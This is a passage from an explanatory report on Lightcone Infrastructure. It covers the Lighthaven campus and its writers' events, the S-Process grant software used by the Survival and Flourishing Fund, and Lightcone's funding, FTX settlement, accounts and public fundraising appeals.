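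This deals with Pace's complaints quite well. A weekend event is easy to change the next time, and Lightcone can host people without committing to them for years. Charging also removes much of the reason to compete for the team's favour, though not all of it, because Lightcone gives large discounts, sometimes the whole price, to projects it thinks make the world better.

At the end of 2024, Habryka still thought the community's harms were about as large as its benefits, so he had not built Lighthaven out of renewed trust in the community as a whole. The team seems to think it can now choose more carefully which parts of it to help.

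The long-term plan is for visitors to gradually become residents. Habryka compares the visitors to a river and the residents to the shore built up by its sediment. Some weekend visitors would return for a programme of several weeks, some of those would stay for months, and a few would stay for years. He hopes the campus will eventually house a successor to the Future of Humanity Institute, an Oxford research centre that closed in 2024, but he wants to grow it slowly.

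By the end of 2024 the shore consisted of six people, one of them Wentworth. That is far fewer than in the old office or the hub of 500 that the team had imagined in 2021, though the small number is partly deliberate. Habryka thought it would take another two to three years to know whether the campus had improved the writing on LessWrong and elsewhere. He also thought that a new reader usually needs three or four years of meeting people and talking things through to become an active contributor. Lighthaven opened for bookings in September 2023, so the first people to do this there would finish in late 2026 or 2027.

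### LessOnline and Inkhaven

Outside organisations run almost all of Lighthaven's events. Lightcone organised two itself in 2025, both for writers. LessOnline, an annual gathering for bloggers that began in 2024, drew over 600 people, including Yudkowsky and Scott Alexander, and was then the largest event Lighthaven had hosted. The 360 people who filled in the feedback form rated the event 8.5 out of 10 on average and the venue 9.1. LessOnline took the core team about half as much work as it had in 2024.

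Inkhaven provides better evidence about the campus's effect on LessWrong. In November 2025, 41 writers paid to attend Inkhaven, where they spent the month at Lighthaven and published a blog post every day. They wrote 212 of LessWrong's 748 posts that month. Their posts received an average of 50 points from readers' votes, against 27.8 for the rest, and made up 11 of the month's top 20. Habryka concludes that an Inkhaven post was about twice as likely as another post to reach the top 20, but these figures make it roughly three times as likely, since about 5.2% of Inkhaven posts (11 of 212) reached the top 20, against about 1.7% of the others (9 of 536).

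Some of this advantage probably comes from selection. Forty-one people who publish daily for 30 days produce about 1,230 posts, so only around one in six went on LessWrong. The writers presumably picked the ones they thought would do well there. They also cared enough about writing to pay for a month of it, whereas the comparison group includes everyone else who posted. A fairer test would compare the same writers' posts before and after the programme.

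Still, the volume of posts alone changed the site for a while. One reader had found the front page increasingly "corporate" by September, with the interesting discussion happening in short informal notes. The reader thought Inkhaven had brought that discussion back to full posts on a much wider range of subjects, and wanted the participants to keep posting daily after they left.

### Whom the campus serves

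As Inkhaven began, one participant published a case against Lightcone, its host. Samin (2025), in *Reasons against donating to Lightcone Infrastructure*, objected that Lighthaven had hosted an event with Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as a speaker. According to Samin, Habryka had also said that AI companies could hire the venue, perhaps at a higher price, to recruit people for work on making AI more capable. Samin had donated to Lightcone and somewhat regretted it, as did some friends who had given money because they thought the campus existed to help humanity survive. Readers voted the post down to a score of −60, and several objected to its tone and its personal criticism of Habryka, but these reactions are little evidence of whether the complaint about the venue is right.

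Habryka called Samin's account of the policy "technically true" but said everything depended on the size of the surcharge. He had in mind three or four times the usual cost or more, possibly enough to cover a large part of Lightcone's running costs for many months. He argued that at a high enough price, the company would almost certainly lose more than it gained. This is hard to accept, because a company would normally agree only if it expected the event to be worth the money, and the bill would be trivial for the largest AI companies. His case is stronger if it rests on what Lightcone could do with the income. Someone who thinks Lightcone's work makes AI much safer might reasonably accept one more recruiting event in exchange for months of that work. But a donor who gave money so that the venue would never help these companies has no reason to accept the trade, and would have wanted to know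 about the policy before giving.

Outside journalists have paid more attention to the atmosphere than to the booking policy. *The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion* (Metz, 2025), in the *New York Times*, described the old hotel, a gated complex with stone fountains and neoclassical statues, as a "temple" to the pursuit of AI and the future of humanity. *Public hands* (Thornton, 2026), in the *Oakland Review of Books*, was much more hostile. Thornton, who had gone with a friend to an evening for people afraid that AI would kill them, mocked the guests' soft hands, the artificial grass and an espresso machine worth up to $16,000. Thornton thought the panellists talked about AI as if it were their naughty toddler. The moderator kept referring to a crowd of 500, but Thornton put it at about 70, and later 30. When he asked the sceptics to raise their hands, one of the panellists led them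 to a separate room.

The piece is satirical and covers a single evening, so it is weak evidence of how the campus usually works. But Thornton also noticed posters throughout the buildings for a march from OpenAI's headquarters to Anthropic's and then City Hall, to ask for a pause in AI development.

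## Grant software, funders and accounts

The grant software has handled far more money than any other project Habryka listed in 2021. Lightcone built it with SFF, which uses it to run the S-Process (short for "Simulation Process"). SFF also provides part of Lightcone's budget, so Lightcone is among those who benefit from the software it helped build.

### How the S-Process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) describes the procedure in its announcement of grants for the second half of 2023. For every applicant, each evaluator states how much good a further dollar would do at each level of funding. This value normally falls as the grant grows, because an organisation pays for its most useful work first. The software then goes through the evaluators in turn, each time assigning a little money to the applicant that evaluator thinks would make the best use of it. The evaluators vote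 on which applicants to discuss in meetings and revise their figures, and the software recalculates the grants each time. The figures become final at the end of the last meeting.

The funder rates the evaluators in much the same way, by stating how valuable it would be to let each of them direct more money. The funder can change these ratings to see which grants would result from trusting different people, which is the "simulation" in the name. In 2023 the funders could also adjust the final amounts, and SFF lets them make grants that the process did not endorse.

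In an invented example, a funder lets two evaluators, Ana and Ben, direct $30,000 each, and the software assigns $10,000 at a time. The table gives the value each evaluator puts on an applicant's first, second and third $10,000. Both think any more would be worthless.

| Applicant | Ana's values | Ben's values |
|---|---|---|
| Research group | 10, 6, 2 | 5, 4, 3 |
| Conference | 4, 3, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
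| Newsletter | 0, 0, 0 | 9, 7, 1 |

Ana directs her first $10,000 to the research group, and Ben directs his to the newsletter. Both do the same on their second turn. Ana values a third $10,000 for the research group at only 2, so she picks the conference, which she values at 4. Ben values a third $10,000 for the newsletter at only 1, so he picks the research group, which he values at 3. The research group ends up with $30,000, the newsletter with $20,000 and the conference with $10,000. If the funder trusted Ana more and let her direct $40,000 and Ben only $20,000, each of the three would get $20,000.

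The newsletter does well even though Ana thinks it is worthless. SFF deliberately designed the system to favour applicants that excite at least one evaluator over those that everyone finds acceptable. This helps unusual projects that a committee might turn down, but it also lets one mistaken enthusiast direct a lot of money. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024), the 2024 round also included a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's values. It directed about $1.7 million of the $19 million recommended.

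### From $30 million to over $100 million

At the end of 2024, Lightcone Infrastructure said the software had been used to distribute over $100 million in five years, up from the 2021 figure of $30 million. It named the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, as another user. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) expected to distribute $19.9 million from its 2024 round. The figure for 2025 was $34.9 million, but SFF's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists nearly $10 million of this as conditional on donations from other people. SFF also published *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025), which lists recommendations beyond what Tallinn would fund, so that other donors could use the evaluators' work.

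In 2023 Lightcone ran its own grant round, Lightspeed Grants. Tallinn was the largest funder of both this round and the concurrent SFF round, but the two had different evaluators. SFF waited for Lightspeed's decisions before finalizing its own, to avoid accidentally overfunding anyone who had applied to both. Lightspeed recommended $9.62 million in grants of between $1,000 and $493,000, slightly more in total than the $9.16 million from SFF's own process. Most of Lightspeed's grants were for AI safety work, but one was for a vegan nutrition project.

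Habryka's best guess is that the S-Process roughly doubled the cost-effectiveness of the money, and he is more confident that the improvement was at least 20 to 30%. On $100 million, a 20% improvement would be worth another $20 million in grants. But this is his own estimate of his team's work, and he doesn't compare the grants with what Tallinn would otherwise have funded. The best outside evidence is that Tallinn keeps using the procedure with his own money, though he might also do that because it saves him time, even if the grants were no better.

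Building tools for funders also made it harder for Lightcone to ask them for money. Habryka did not feel comfortable applying to Lightspeed Grants, because Lightcone ran the programme and would have come close to judging its own application. Lightcone received nothing from it, according to SFF's list of the awards. Habryka had also spent 10 to 20% of his time over five years as a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to reduce existential risk. By the end of 2024, Lightcone had therefore never applied to that fund or to the related EA Infrastructure Fund. Funders other than SFF were also less keen to pay for grant software than for Lightcone's other projects.

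Despite the conflict of interest, the EA Infrastructure Fund gave Lightcone a grant in 2025. Lightcone reports that it did less work on funding tools that year, largely because it lacked the money. But it took in the AI Risk Mitigation Fund, which managers of the Long-Term Future Fund had founded in 2024, and hoped to expand it.

Habryka expected such tools to become much more important. In late 2025 he guessed that employees of the AI company Anthropic might be trying to give away over $5 billion a year by the end of 2026, but that only about half would reach anyone. He thought that Lightcone's experience put it in a good position to help, but that its fairly adversarial stance toward AI companies made it a poor fit for handling all of that money.

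### A $10.5 million year

Lightcone spent heavily itself while it was renovating Lighthaven. In 2023 a prospective donor asked to see its finances, and Lightcone gave this breakdown of the previous year:

| Project | Spending |
|---|---|
| Renovating the campus | $6.25 million |
| Shared offices and houses for visitors | $2.25 million |
| LessWrong | $1.2 million |
| Administration and other projects | $0.8 million |
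| Total | $10.5 million |

The renovation took about 60% of the money and LessWrong about 11%. Lightcone warned that the table was pretty misleading, because a renovation lasts for years and this one had added about $3.2 million to the property's value. Subtracting that increase leaves $7.3 million, which may be why Habryka later said Lightcone had been an $8 million-a-year organisation.

FTX had supported much of this spending. The FTX Future Fund never gave Lightcone money specifically for Lighthaven, but Habryka says it encouraged him to expand aggressively, so he had not planned for the campus to pay for itself. After FTX collapsed, Lightcone made deep cuts and planned to spend a net $3 million over the following year. It budgeted $1.6 million for nine core staff, $1 million for interest on the campus, $1.3 million for maintenance and the last of the renovation, and $100,000 for software.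 It hoped to take in $1 million in rent.

### The FTX settlement and Tallinn's advance

FTX's bankruptcy estate, which collects money for the company's creditors, sued Lightcone over FTX money it had already received, and they settled. By Habryka's account, Lightcone returned around half of its FTX funding and spent another 15% of it on legal fees, leaving about 35%. The case also took up most of Habryka's energy for a year.

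Tallinn and a related funding organisation, Survival and Flourishing .Com, provided $1.7 million towards the settlement. Instead of requiring direct repayment, Tallinn would give Lightcone only half of what SFF recommended for it in future, until he had withheld $1.29 million. SFF would have to recommend $2.58 million to reach that total. Tallinn and Habryka had agreed on less than the full $1.7 million because Tallinn thought this fairer after some complicated negotiations.

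It recommended $513,500 in 2024 and $1,311,000 in 2025. If Tallinn applied the rule to both grants in full, he would hold back about $912,000, leaving $378,000 still to be held back. That fits reasonably well with Habryka's statement in late 2025 that a successful fundraiser would bring Lightcone very close to receiving its full grants again.

### Open Philanthropy and SFF's recusals

Open Philanthropy stopped funding Lightcone for a different reason. Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, supplied most of Open Philanthropy's money and would no longer accept recommendations to fund Lightcone. It also ruled out almost any other project that involved building the rationality community, even as a small part of its work. Habryka attributes the decision to worries about Moskovitz's reputation, and says that most Open Philanthropy staff who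 work on AI safety still think LessWrong is well worth funding.

Eli Rose of Open Philanthropy was more guarded, though he thought Lightcone was a reasonable choice for donors who shared its goals. Because Good Ventures had left the area, Open Philanthropy never decided whether to continue the funding or how much to give, and Rose was not sure what it would have decided. Open Philanthropy's surveys had been favourable, but it might not have kept paying for everything Lightcone had taken on since.

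That left SFF, where about half the evaluators usually had to stand aside from decisions about Lightcone, often because they were friends of the team. This can matter a lot in a system that relies on enthusiasts. In the invented example, the newsletter would get nothing if Ben had to stand aside, because Ana sees no value in it. Habryka is probably right that the rule costs Lightcone money. But while friends may know the work best, they may also overrate it, so the amount they would have given is not a good measure of what Lightcone deserves.

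The 2025 grant suggests that Lightcone depended on a few strong supporters. SFF had one group of six general evaluators and two groups of three who focused on fairness and freedom. The general evaluators assigned Lightcone about 8% of the money they directed, while the simulated average evaluator assigned it about 1%. Recusals may explain part of this difference.

Habryka estimated very roughly that Lightcone had about a sixth of its former funding left. He treated its three funders as equal, with two no longer giving and the third giving half as much as before. Individual donors kept it going through 2023. The cryptocurrency founders Vitalik Buterin and Jed McCaleb gave $1 million each, and Scott Alexander gave $100,000.

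When a reader of the 2024 appeal suggested halving salaries, Habryka replied that Lightcone had already halved them, on average, for the previous six to eight months. He had given up all of his own salary and donated about $300,000. He did not think this could last, and expected to lose people if it continued.

### The separation from CFAR

CFAR was Lightcone's fiscal sponsor, receiving donations on its behalf and handling some of the administration, until Lightcone left for a charity of its own. SFF's records show roughly when that happened, because SFF assigned Lightcone's $410,000 grant to CFAR in late 2023 and the 2024 grant to Lightcone Infrastructure Inc.

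Habryka doesn't explain the reason for the move in either of his large public appeals. The move made the legal arrangement match how the two organisations already worked. A CFAR board member who recommended donating to Lightcone in 2025 said some ties remained.

Lightcone now sponsors other projects itself. Sponsors usually charge 6 to 12% of a project's income, but Lightcone mostly charges nothing. It received about $1 million for such projects in 2025. SFF's recommendations that year included $258,000 for John Wentworth's research and $371,000 for AI Lab Watch, a project that monitors AI companies, both payable to Lightcone. This money is separate from the $1,311,000 for Lightcone's own work.

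### Lighthaven's accounts

Lighthaven earned much more than Habryka had expected, but it also cost more to run. The figures below are in millions of dollars. The 2025 upkeep figure is Lighthaven's $3.6 million in costs minus $1 million in interest.

| | 2024 forecast | 2024 result | 2025 forecast | 2025 result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upkeep, including staff and taxes | 0.8 | 1.6 | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| Interest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
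| Revenue | 1.0 | 1.8 | 2.6 | 3.2 |
| Left for donors to cover | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 |

In 2024, revenue and upkeep were both $800,000 above the forecast, so donors still had to provide $800,000. In 2025, revenue beat the forecast by $600,000, but upkeep was $1 million higher than planned. Habryka had expected upkeep to stay flat because he saw many inefficiencies to remove, but this was clearly too optimistic.

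The gap may still shrink, because about $300,000 of the 2025 costs was property tax, and Lightcone has applied for an exemption that would refund it. Without the tax, Lighthaven would have been about $100,000 short. It would still have its debt, because the $1 million a year, about 6% of the hotel's purchase price, is interest and doesn't reduce the principal.

The campus also relied heavily on one client. MATS, the training programme that had used the old offices, paid about $1.2 million of the 2025 revenue and booked the venue for five months, but was moving its summer programme to its own space. MATS paid less per day than almost any other client, so Habryka thought its departure would raise revenue in the long run, though he expected an increase of only $100,000 to $200,000 in 2026.

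Lightcone's own events made little difference to these totals. LessOnline made a profit of $50,000 to $100,000 in 2025. Inkhaven charged writers $2,000 to $4,000 each, with financial help for about half, and raised about $75,000 from sponsors. Habryka estimates that Inkhaven still cost Lightcone about $50,000, mainly because other clients could have rented the campus that month.

Lightcone spent $3.1 million more than it earned in 2025, and donations covered almost exactly that amount. Lighthaven accounted for $0.4 million of the gap, and LessWrong and the other projects for $1.7 million. The remaining $1 million was Lighthaven's interest for 2024, which Lightcone had persuaded its lender to postpone.

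### Two appeals to the public

Lightcone had around $200,000 in the bank when it asked the public for $3 million at the end of 2024. Habryka wrote that the first million would keep it going until May, the second until the next interest payment in November, and the third until the end of the year. Lightcone offered donors T-shirts and plaques, and raised the price of a bench with a plaque from $1,000 to $2,000 because it did not have enough benches. The first donor gave $150,000 and had a garden at Lighthaven named after him.

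The appeal had raised over $2.1 million when it ended in January 2025. Habryka had feared that raising less than $2 million would probably mean shutting Lightcone down or making very extensive cuts. Later grants from SFF and the EA Infrastructure Fund helped Lightcone make the postponed interest payment without borrowing against a building it owned next to the campus.

A year later, Lightcone had less than a month's money in the bank and asked for $2 million to continue its work, with a target of $3 million. Habryka expected to close it and start selling Lighthaven if it raised less than $1.4 million and had no firm promises of more. At $1.4 million, it could stay open by taking out a loan on the neighbouring building, which would add about $70,000 a year in interest. With $2 million, it could probably take on another major project and hire one or two people.

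SFF agreed to match the first $2.6 million in donations to Lightcone at 12.5%, which would provide up to $325,000. Lightcone had applied for a 25% match, but Tallinn kept half because of the FTX advance.

One of its donation pages showed $1,457,155 in June 2026, just above the level at which Habryka had expected to close. A match on that sum would add about $182,000. Large donors can also send money directly to Lightcone, so the total was probably higher.

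### The cost of LessWrong alone

Samin, who had objected to Lighthaven's booking policy, also argued that supporting LessWrong costs much less than Lightcone spends. The 2025 budget bears this out. Habryka expected about 65% of the core staff's time to go to the site, or roughly $0.9 million of their $1.4 million cost. He also budgeted $120,000 for hosting and software, bringing the total to a little over $1 million, compared with $4.45 million for the whole organisation.

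The difference for donors is smaller, because Lighthaven's clients pay most of its costs. Habryka expected to need $1.9 million in donations for an ordinary year, so running only LessWrong at its current level would save donors a bit less than half of that. Advertising would hardly help, since he estimates it would earn about $40,000 a year.

LessWrong could cost far less if somebody just kept the archive online and paid a few moderators. Habryka has promised to find a good home for the site's content if Lightcone closes, but he does not expect to be willing to run the site on a much smaller budget in the long term. He thinks much of Lightcone's impact in 2025 probably came from *AI 2027* and other projects that a flexible team could take on at short notice. This is a reasonable argument for funding the team, but a weak one for a donor who only wants to keep LessWrong open.

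Several readers wanted to choose which Lightcone projects their donations funded. The critic who thought LessWrong drew writing away from blogs wished Lightcone would split into two or three organisations, so that they could recommend Lighthaven alone. Another reader valued LessWrong immensely as it was but thought that funding more features might make it worse, and asked whether donors could support the projects separately. This reader became more optimistic about further work on the site after reading Habryka's further explanation and comparing older versions of the site.
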